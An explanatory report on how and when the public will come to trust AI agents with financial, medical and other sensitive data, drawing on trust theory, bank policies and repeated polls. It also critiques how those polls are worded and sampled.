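# How long until people trust AI agents with sensitive personal data: forecasting public trust

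## What it means to trust an agent with sensitive data

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a person, such as sending an email, booking a flight or paying a bill, as well as answering questions. To do these things, it often needs information that its user would not give to a stranger. A woman who wants help with her household finances might first decide whether an agent may see her bank account, which shows her salary, her rent and her payments to a clinic. Later, she might decide whether it may pay the electricity bill from that account. Both decisions involve the same software, company and bank, but she can reasonably say yes to one and no to the other.

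Companies already distinguish between letting an agent see financial data and letting it move money. In May 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States link their bank accounts through Plaid, a firm that connects accounts to other apps (Quartz, 2026). Free users in the US now have the feature too, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can review users' spending, subscriptions and investments, but it cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. Banks have taken a similar position on other companies' agents. Within one week in October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, although authorized connectors may read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

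How soon most people will want to go further depends partly on the data. High-stakes personal data are those whose misuse can cause serious or lasting harm, chiefly financial, medical and identity data and private messages. Some of this harm is easier to undo than the rest. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment and can always issue a new card, but nobody can make a diagnosis private again once an employer has read it.

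### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because she expects that party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control it.

Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it. In their model, a person takes the risk only if her trust in the other party exceeds the risk she sees in the situation. This explains how the woman with the electricity bill behaves. Her opinion of the agent may be the same on both occasions, but paying is riskier than looking, so the same trust is enough for looking but not for paying. This is also why Mayer and colleagues held that the question "Do you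 trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

They named three qualities that lead one person to trust another. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with its most important client. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the other person accepts. Each can be present without the others. An agent may be very good at comparing savings accounts (ability) but still recommend the one that earns its maker a commission (a lack of benevolence). Consumers seem to have such doubts, at least according to the banks in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

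The theory may not fit software at all. Mayer and colleagues meant it for a party that seems to act with a will of its own. A farmer who plants a crop, in their example, takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. An AI agent arguably seems to have less of a will than an employee but more than the weather. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, adapted the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. It replaces ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

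Their other contribution was to compare trust with trustworthiness, which from here on means how reliable and well-behaved a system actually is, whatever people believe about it. Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

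Lee and See described a second way trust can be mismatched to a machine's abilities, which they called poor resolution. A large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in how much people trust it. Forecasters therefore can't predict trust from trustworthiness alone. Agents could become far more reliable within a year while public trust hardly moved, and trust could also rise without any improvement in the agents.

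### Four levels of access

An access level is how much an agent may do with a person's data or accounts. Four are enough for most purposes.

| Access level | Example | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|
| See pasted data | A patient copies one blood-test result into a chat and asks what it means | A stranger obtains the result, or the patient acts on a wrong explanation |
| Read a connected account | ChatGPT follows balances and transactions through Plaid | A thief obtains a full record of someone's spending and uses it for fraud or blackmail |
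| Act with approval | The agent prepares a transfer and waits for the customer to confirm it | The customer confirms a payment to a fraudster without checking it |
| Act without approval | The agent pays bills and buys goods under a standing instruction | The agent empties the account before anyone notices |

The order holds only within a single kind of data. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 a week on groceries without asking probably exposes its user to less risk than one that can only read her psychiatric notes.

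An agent does not move up the access levels above simply by becoming more capable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defined autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and argued that it is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can still require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. They also separated autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator may be quite harmless even if it runs all day unsupervised. The access levels combine autonomy and tool access. Connecting an account instead of pasting data changes what the agent can reach, and letting it act without approval reduces the user's involvement.

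Published scales of autonomy are a poor substitute for a plain list of permissions, because they use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes one scale on which the "consultant" is an AI that speaks only when a human calls on it. On another scale in the compendium, by Feng and colleagues, the "consultant" is the user, and the agent does most of the planning. The term "approver" can also mislead, because on Feng and colleagues' scale an approver needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past, which is much looser oversight than confirming each payment.

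People do not always know which level of access they have granted. Major US banks have detected outside agents in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, and in many cases the customer had probably given the agent a username and password, against the bank's terms. Anyone who logs in with a customer's password can generally do whatever the customer can, so a customer who only wanted a summary of her spending may also have let the agent make payments. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, cited security risks when he announced that the bank blocks outside agents from logging in, according to Hong (2026), *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*.

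### The model, the company and the rules

Trusting an agent with sensitive data usually involves three separate judgments. The first is about the model, which may misread a bank statement or pay the wrong person. The second is about the company that holds the data, which may lose it, sell it or use it for something new. The third is about the laws, contracts and bank policies that protect the user by determining who bears a loss.

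A person may trust an AI agent's accuracy but not the company that runs it, or the reverse. Someone may find ChatGPT's picture of her spending accurate and still not want OpenAI to have it. Greater accuracy would not ease her worry, which is about what the company keeps. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days, but her conversations about those data remain until she deletes them, and a setting determines whether they are used to train future models. Another person may have complete confidence in the bank that has held his savings for thirty years, yet doubt that any AI model, including the bank's own, will send the right sum to the right place.

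A third customer might have no complaint about the model or the company but reasonably refuse because nobody can tell him who pays for a mistake. *划清界限* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks outside agents because neither it nor the customer controls them, and it is unclear who is responsible when they go wrong. Even the facts may be hard to establish, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized. Bankers discussed this problem in November at the conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

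Good rules can also substitute for trust. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with those they do not trust when some outside control would punish bad conduct. Similarly, a customer might let a mediocre agent pay her bills because she trusts that every wrong payment would be fully refunded.

Measuring all this with a questionnaire is difficult, as a recent Chinese study illustrates. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, began with 14 statements about competence, benevolence, integrity, emotional responsiveness and transparency. They tried them on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and then surveyed 934 adults in December 2025. Using factor analysis, a technique that groups together statements which people tend to answer alike, they kept ten statements in three groups:

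- Instrumental trust (three statements) is confidence that the tools are capable, consistent and responsive to one's needs.
- Relational trust (four statements) includes "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health."
- Transparency-grounded trust (three statements) includes "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs."

On the second half of the sample, this three-part structure fitted the answers much better than a single general factor did (a comparative fit index of 0.967 against 0.767, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, the answers did not divide into ability, benevolence and integrity. Both statements about integrity and two of the three about benevolence grouped with the statements about competence, and the researchers dropped them. It seems that respondents who found the tools capable also tended to find them honest and well-meaning.

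The transparency statements are the weak part of the scale. People who agree that they *would* trust a tool more if it explained itself are not saying that they trust it now, and may mean something closer to the opposite. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three groups of statements together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. Yet the transparency statements make up a third of the overall score, so a wary person can appear trusting. The researchers acknowledge that the conditional wording may draw out a different kind of answer.

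The scale's omissions matter more here. Privacy and accountability came up in the interviews, but the researchers treated them as conditions surrounding trust and left them out of the ten statements. The statements also concern generative AI tools in general and don't mention access to an account. A rise in scores would therefore be evidence about trust in the model, but hardly any about trust in the company or the rules. Even trust in the model and trust in the company can be hard to separate in practice. One interviewee distrusted generative AI as a whole because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. The respondents were also a young, educated online panel, with an average age of 29, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

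### Questions that can have a date

When people will trust AI agents depends on who the people are, which data they hand over, what level of access they give, how many of them must do so, and whether trust is measured by what they say or what they do. People who agree on the facts could therefore still give different dates. Some Americans had let agents into their bank accounts by October 2026, so under a loose definition the date has already passed. If trust means that most adults let an agent pay without asking, the date may be many years off, and four of the largest US financial firms do not currently allow outside agents to do this.

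Stated willingness is what people tell a survey they would allow, while observed use is what they have actually connected, disclosed or delegated. The two often differ, and neither is the same as trust. Lai and colleagues note that people also use a technology because it is convenient, because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative. They may not use one they do trust if their bank blocks it.

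A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. Here are three versions of the question, all about adults in the United States, that could have one.

*By what date will at least half of US adults say they would let an AI agent read their main bank account?* This resolves when two polls by different organizations, no more than twelve months apart, each put the share at 50% or above, counting "probably" as a yes. Each poll needs a random sample of at least 1,000 adults, and its question must name an AI agent and the bank account, and rule out payments. Two polls are needed because a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a single result of 51% proves little. The date is the last day of interviewing for the later poll.

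*By what date will a quarter of US adults have a medical record connected to an AI agent?* This question measures trust by what people do. A connection counts only if it has been live for at least 30 days, and pasting in a test result does not count. Company records would be the best evidence, but they count only if someone has removed duplicates, since one person may have accounts with several companies. Without such records, a random-sample survey of at least 1,000 adults can settle the question by asking what they have connected. A survey is less reliable because some people will have forgotten a connection or never understood that they made one.

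*By what date will one in ten US adults let an AI agent make payments without approving each one?* A person counts if, in each of three consecutive months, an agent made at least one such payment from their bank account or card and chose the payee, the amount or the timing. An ordinary direct debit does not qualify. The evidence should be a count of people, not transactions, published by a regulator, a central bank or a payment network. If no such count has been published by the forecast's closing date, the question is void rather than a "no", because missing data does not show reluctance. The forecaster should also record whether the large banks allowed such payments at the time, because a bank's refusal keeps the share down even if its customers are willing.

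## Repeated polls: how trust in AI has moved since 2022

The longest-running polls on trust in AI measure trust in businesses that use AI, in AI brands or in the information that chatbots give, not in agents with access to a bank account. Forecasters still need them, because only a question repeated in the same words shows how fast opinion changes. Among Americans, trust has either risen and then partly fallen or hardly changed, depending on the measure, while use of AI has grown throughout. In most other countries with comparable figures, trust in ChatGPT, at least, has risen.

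### Four American series

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans every spring since 2023, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Bentley-Gallup (2025) covers the first three years, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) adds the fourth. The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing, and *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages the answers for ten AI brands. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center repeated a 2024 question about confidence in US companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people think they can trust information generated by AI.

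| Series | Measure | Readings | Latest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023), 23% (2024), 31% (2025), 27% (2026) | 3,270 adults, online |
| Morning Consult | Average net trust in ten AI brands | 6.2 (January 2025), 12.1 (October 2025), 8.5 (April 2026) | 700 to 5,000 surveys a month per brand |
| Pew | At least "some" confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 32% (August 2024), 33% (February 2026) | 5,119 adults, mostly online |
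| Quinnipiac | Can trust AI's information "most" or "almost all" of the time | 22% (April 2025), 21% (March 2026) | 1,397 adults, by telephone |

Net trust is the share who trust something minus the share who distrust it, in percentage points.

How a pollster finds respondents matters as much as how many there are. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys on AI and left out every poll that people can sign up for themselves. One such poll suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 think the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew put the same question to a randomly chosen panel and got 3%. Roser's five surveys include the latest Gallup and Quinnipiac surveys in the table and a later Pew survey of the same panel, but not Morning Consult's tracker.

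A poll's wording also affects its results. In the spring of 2026, Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac found that 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did, but Quinnipiac doesn't offer that option. A forecaster who compared one pollster's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure could therefore find a large change in opinion when there had been none.

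The only clear year-to-year change in Gallup's series is the jump between May 2024 and May 2025, although Gallup describes the series as two years of gradual improvement and then a halt. The margin of error on a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than the margin on either poll. The two-point rise from 2023 to 2024 has a margin of about 2.3 points and may be only sampling error. The eight-point rise from 2024 to 2025 has a margin of about three points and is almost certainly real. If the 2026 survey was as precise as the one before it, the four-point fall that year has a margin of about 3.6 points. That fall is probably real, but rounding alone could put it inside or outside the margin.

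Trust fell furthest among adults aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Figures for one age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, and Gallup's margin of error for this group is probably wider than the 4.3 points in Pew's larger survey. The ten-point fall is still likely to be real, especially as the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points in the same year.

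Morning Consult's average peaked later than Gallup's, but many Americans have no view of the brands it covers. In March and April 2026, an average of 58% had no view of a given AI brand. For xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, it was 80%, yet xAI counts for as much in the average as OpenAI does. Within the average, Google's Gemini gained six points of net trust over the year to April 2026, while xAI, Meta AI and the AI search engine Perplexity each lost at least five. The change was sharper when Morning Consult asked about AI in general. The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, in a sample of 1,048.

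Pew's two readings are nearly identical, but they do not contradict Gallup's, because Gallup's 2024 and 2026 readings alone would also miss the peak in between. Pew's total also stayed flat while the parties diverged. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to lack confidence in AI companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it. The share lacking confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so some of these changes may reflect opinion about the president rather than AI. Party cannot explain everything, though, because Gallup found the largest recent fall among Republicans, from 41% to 35%.

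Quinnipiac found no real change in how much people trust AI's information but a large increase in pessimism about its effects. In less than a year, the share who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who expect more good fell by only four points and the share with no answer fell by seven. Many of the new pessimists may therefore have previously had no opinion rather than been optimists. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that the share expecting more harm was 53% by September 2026 and that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

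### More use, no more trust

While trust stayed flat or fell, use grew quickly. Pew found that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in August 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. Pew changed the wording from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", but that probably makes the rise look smaller than it was, since someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. Quinnipiac also found that the share of respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026.

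Americans' opinion of what AI can do has also improved. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who told Gallup that AI is worse than people at giving financial advice fell by six points, and the share who said so of medical advice fell by five. Most of that change went to the middle answer, that AI does about as well as people, rather than to the answer that AI is better.

These findings are compatible, because people can trust an AI model without trusting the company behind it, and Gallup's question about businesses is mostly about the company. Young adults may be an example. They trust businesses' use of AI less than other Americans do, but in a November 2025 survey by the research organization NORC, 55% of them had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 50% of all adults. The survey had only 1,090 respondents of all ages, so a difference this small is weak evidence.

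According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives have at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never use it. NORC takes this as a sign that familiarity builds confidence, which would suggest that trust rises as use grows.

Between April and November 2025, NORC found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. If trust depended only on how often a person uses AI, and each group was as trusting in April as in November, overall trust would have risen from about 43% to about 51% over those seven months. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data can't show whether this happened. Quinnipiac asked a similar question in April 2025 and March 2026 and found no increase in trust. Either the people who took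 up AI were mostly those who already trusted it, or something else lowered trust at the same time. In both cases, forecasters cannot assume that more users will bring a predictable gain in trust.

### Trust with personal data

The repeated question closest to sensitive data comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people in about 30 countries whether they trust companies that use AI to keep their personal data safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford University, reports that 50% agreed in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. The set of countries changed over the years, so differences of two or three points mean little. Trust in data protection probably did not change, even though the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 54% to 59% in the same surveys.

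Americans are even more pessimistic. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% said that greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said it would make it more secure. Pew has asked this question only once, so the result doesn't show a trend. The worry also seems to affect behavior. In the same survey, 54% of people who do not use chatbots named concern about how their personal information would be used as a major reason for not using them, more than the 45% who named inaccurate answers. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%.

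In a small German study, trust in AI's reliability rose while trust in the safety of data shared with it fell. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months. Participants rated AI's reliability and the safety of their data from 1 to 8. The average reliability rating rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then dipped to 4.9, while the average data safety rating fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 4.9. Over the same period, the share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%.

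The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, all volunteers. Some people joined or left between rounds, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats the first and last rounds as separate samples gives the one-point fall in the data safety rating a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the fall could be due to chance. The study is best read as an example of how the two ratings could diverge, which larger surveys would need to confirm.

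### Other countries

Americans' trust in AI is a poor guide to trust in the rest of the world. Morning Consult compares countries by net trust in ChatGPT, the AI brand it tracks in the most places. In spring 2026, net trust was 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but 21.8 in Germany, 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada.

The direction of change also differs between countries. Laughlin reports that trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of 15 countries over the year to April 2026, with the largest gains in Indonesia (11.0 points), India (9.9) and Brazil (8.2). It fell only in the United States (by 1.4 points), Canada (3.1) and Australia (6.5).

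The data only partly support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely a feature of the rich English-speaking countries. In Britain, trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points, as much as in Sweden. Net trust is 10.0 among the Dutch and 10.5 among the Swedes, slightly lower than among the British and much lower than among Americans. Trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries, including by six points in the United States, so even Americans have not turned against every chatbot.

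In Japan, the shares of people who use ChatGPT and Gemini each grew by about 15.5 percentage points in a year, and trust in both rose over the same period. Laughlin points out that Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic, which gives Gemini an advantage. If that is right, some of people's trust in an AI product comes from the trust they already had in its maker.

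Very high figures from poorer countries may overstate public trust. Stanford HAI notes that Nigerian respondents to a separate online survey of 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. If Morning Consult reaches similar people, its figure of 80 is too high for the country as a whole. Trust can also grow alongside worry. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than anywhere else. Over the following year, Indians' trust in ChatGPT rose by almost ten points.

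Countries also differ in how much people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In the Ipsos survey, the share who did averaged 54% and ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Since good rules can substitute for trust in a company, a Singaporean may be more willing than an American to connect a bank account to the same agent. A forecast for one country should therefore not assume that trust will change at the rate seen in another.

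### Drawing a straight line

The simplest way to forecast from a series of polls is to extend the trend. By the summer of 2025, Gallup's figure for Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had risen from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, or five points a year. At that rate, it would reach 36% in 2026 and a majority, 51%, in 2029.

The actual figure for 2026 was 27%, nine points below the line. A new line drawn from 2023 to 2026 rises six points in three years, or two points a year. At that rate, trust would take another eleven and a half years to gain the 23 points needed to reach 50%, so the first survey to show a majority would be in 2038, nine years later than the earlier line implied. Other ways of drawing the line give different dates.

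| Line through | Change per year | First survey with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2025 | +5 points | 2029 |
| 2023 and 2026 | +2 points | 2038 |
| All four readings (best fit) | +2.6 points | 2034 |
| 2025 and 2026 | −4 points | Never |

Sampling error is too small to explain the miss. Allowing for it in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 surveys gives a forecast range of 31% to 41% for 2026, and 27% is well outside that range. The mistake was to assume that opinion would keep moving at the same speed. A margin of error accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for the chance that public opinion changes.

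Sampling error makes long forecasts much less precise than they look. The six-point rise from 2023 to 2026 has a margin of about three points, so the true rate could be anything from one to three points a year. Trust would reach a majority in 2034 at the fastest of these rates and in the late 2040s at the slowest. These dates also assume that trust rises in a straight line, which cannot continue forever, since at five points a year, for example, it would pass 100% in 2039.

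Even a correct date would not answer the questions set out earlier. Gallup counts people who trust businesses "some" as trusting, but many of them might still refuse to let an AI agent read their bank statements. Some people who distrust businesses in general might allow it for a bank they know.

### Why the polls cannot explain the changes

Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall as the news filled with deepfakes, privacy and mental-health incidents involving chatbots, and layoffs that companies attributed to AI. Any of these may have contributed, but the polls show only that trust fell at about the same time, when much else was also happening. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to compare, for example, people who had heard of a particular incident with otherwise similar people who had not.

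Yearly polls can also make a brief change in opinion look like a trend. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September 2026. A month later the figures were 46% and 45%. Gallup interviews people for about a week each spring. If opinion really can swing that far in a month, part of the difference between two Gallup polls may depend on which week Gallup chose. But answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good barely changed between March and September, so some measures appear steadier than others.

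The published totals do not show who changed their minds. A four-point fall in trust could mean that 4% of people became distrustful, or that 14% did while 10% went the other way. The totals also do not show whether people lost trust after using AI or without ever using it. Only a survey that follows the same people over time can show this, preferably by questioning them before and after they connect an account to an AI agent.

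One alternative is to look at the reasons people give without being asked. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Posts expressing trust modestly outnumbered those expressing distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. The most common reason for either view was the writer's own experience with AI, which suggests that better products could raise trust, at least among people who use them. But the posts came from 39 forums devoted mainly to AI, whose members are not typical of the public, and the stated reason for an opinion is not always its cause. The human raters who labeled the sample posts also reached only moderate agreement.

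A poll question can change in meaning over time even if its wording stays the same. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents. Polls so far have therefore mostly measured trust in software that answers questions. As agents become familiar, people who hear the same question may start to think of software that can spend their money, and their answers could change even if their opinion of chatbots stays the same.

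## Polls on giving agents money, health and account access

By 2026, pollsters were asking whether people would let an AI agent see specific data or take specific actions, such as viewing a test result, freezing a card or paying a bill. The share who said yes ranges from 9% to 74%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, and companies with a commercial interest paid for most of the surveys. Even so, the tasks rank in much the same order across surveys. More people accept an AI that watches their money than one that spends it, and more accept one that waits for approval than one that acts without it.

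### Showing data to an agent

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,306 Americans who already ask chatbots about their health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Only 29% said extremely or very comfortable, but another 42% said somewhat, so the share who are comfortable is either 29% or 71%, depending on whether "somewhat" counts. The people asked represent roughly a third of all adults, so about a quarter of adults would be at least somewhat comfortable even if no one else were.

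Older Americans are warier. In a February 2026 survey by AARP, an organization for people over 50, 69% were not comfortable sharing health information with an AI tool designed for health. Among those who use AI, 23% said they were likely to share documents such as test results, and 21% said they were likely to connect their medical records or wellness apps. These two figures are almost the same, even though connecting records or apps exposes far more data than sharing one document, and for longer. Some people may decide whether to trust an AI tool with their health at all, and think less about how much data it gets.

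People are less willing to share financial data than most other kinds. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Asked what they would share with an AI agent, 38% said their location, 34% their purchase history and 15% their financial information, while 32% would share nothing. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 US bank customers and found that 72% were concerned about sharing their financial situation with generative AI tools.

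People who are concerned about privacy may still share their data, so Deloitte's figure does not mean that only the other 28% would share. The health research organization KFF (2026) found that 77% of Americans were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had already entered their own.

Many more people accept AI that watches an account for fraud. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 62% of a random sample of 4,073 US adults were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if needed. A year later, FIS, which sells software to banks, found that 57% of 2,000 US adults were comfortable with an AI assistant flagging or freezing a suspicious charge without asking first (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*).

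However, a bank that looks for fraud already has the data, so its customers are accepting a new use of their records without letting another company read them. Support was much lower, at 35%, when Consumer Reports described a chatbot that can access an account and fix a billing issue. None of these questions is about giving an outside agent, such as ChatGPT, access to a customer's main bank account. The high support for fraud monitoring is therefore poor evidence of when half of Americans will let an AI agent read their main bank account.

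### From watching to paying

Surveys that ask the same people about several tasks give the best evidence of which tasks people accept first, because the sample and the sponsor stay the same. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture. Visa and Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US adults, according to *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* (Chain Store Age). *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (EY, 2026) reports whether 18,152 people in 23 countries and territories would prefer AI to handle various tasks alone, assist with them, or not be involved.

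| Survey | Watching, comparing or following instructions | Choosing or spending | Acting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues (Accenture) | 74% would have an agent do set tasks, such as renewing a subscription | 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve | 9% would let it buy on its own within limits |
| Chain Store Age (Visa) | 58% are comfortable with it comparing prices | 38% with it completing a purchase | 27% with it spending without limits |
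| Randall (FIS) | 57% are comfortable with it flagging or freezing a charge | 55% with it paying a pre-approved bill, 47% with it sending money | |
| Consumer Reports | 62% are comfortable with it flagging fraud and freezing an account | | 32% with it moving money between accounts, about 24% with it buying routine products |
| EY | | 53% would prefer AI to assist with investment decisions | 14% would prefer AI to make them |

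Support falls from left to right in every row, although the sponsors, countries and questions differ. Other surveys also find strong resistance to letting AI act without approval. In December 2025, 68% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they would never trust AI to act for them unless they reviewed each action. Deloitte found that 83% of bank customers would feel anxious if an agent acted on their finances without approval.

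Freezing a suspicious charge is an exception, because most people accept an AI doing it without approval. This is probably because a mistake is easy to undo. A bank can unfreeze a card within minutes, but money sent to the wrong person may be gone. Consumer Reports found a similar difference between tasks, with 57% uncomfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts and 74% with one applying for credit. This fits the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which riskier tasks require more trust. The four access levels rank agents by how much they may do, but people also seem to care whether the money leaves their control.

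Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card even to complete a purchase they had requested. The payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 people in five European countries and found that 50.1% would not trust an agent with their card details, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Some of this reluctance is about who pays for mistakes. When Consumer Reports asked respondents what would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, 45% chose approving each action in advance and 44% chose full reimbursement for errors. In the FIS survey, 58% named a refund guarantee among their top three conditions for trusting an AI assistant with money.

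### How one public gives both 74% and 18%

In Accenture's survey, 74% of people would trust their own AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. The share who would delegate set tasks is also 74%. A month later, TD Bank surveyed 2,504 Americans, and only 18% would trust AI to make financial recommendations independently (*Artificial Intelligence at the Consumer Inflection Point*, 2026). In Canada, TD asked a question closer to Accenture's, and about one in three people would trust AI over their parents for financial advice, according to Ipsos' *Canadians Are Embracing AI For Everyday Financial Tasks* (2026).

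| Survey | Wording | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Would "trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend" to buy for them | 74% |
| Ipsos | Would trust AI over their parents for financial advice | About 33% |
| TD | Would trust AI to "make financial recommendations independently" | 18% |
| YouGov | How much do you trust AI systems "to go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions?" | 18% at least somewhat |
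| Consumer Reports | "How comfortable or uncomfortable would you be with an AI agent" buying routine products "without needing your approval each time?" | About 24% |

The last two rows quote the survey questions. The first three give the sponsors' summaries, which are less reliable. Elsewhere in its report, TD describes the 18% as people who are comfortable letting AI make important financial decisions. A customer can ignore a recommendation, so it matters whether respondents were asked about recommendations or decisions. The description of Accenture's figure also changed as others repeated it. The Diplomat's *74% of consumers are ready to let an AI agent shop* (2026) describes people who would trust an agent over a friend's recommendation, which doesn't show whether they would let the agent make the purchase.

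The biggest difference is probably that Accenture asked people to compare an agent with their best friend. Someone who would let neither do her shopping can still say which she trusts more. In Accenture's survey, 74% preferred the agent to their best friend, but only 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve. At least 42% of respondents therefore preferred the agent but would not let it choose a purchase, even subject to their approval.

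The polls also differ in the AI's task and how independently it acts. Accenture's agent buys things on the consumer's instructions, which might be as minor as a box of detergent, while TD's AI works "independently" on a person's finances. A shopper could sensibly trust software over her best friend to find cheap detergent and still want to discuss her pension with a human adviser.

The samples also differ. Accenture surveyed 16 countries, including India and Brazil, where trust in ChatGPT is far higher than in the United States, so the American share for the best-friend question is probably below 74%. Nobody can say how much of the 56-point gap this explains, because the two surveys differ in so many other ways.

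TD and Accenture could each have led with a figure from the same survey that points the other way. Nearly half of TD's respondents were interested in an AI banking assistant that would help with tasks such as paying bills and transferring funds. Only 9% of Accenture's respondents would let an agent shop on its own.

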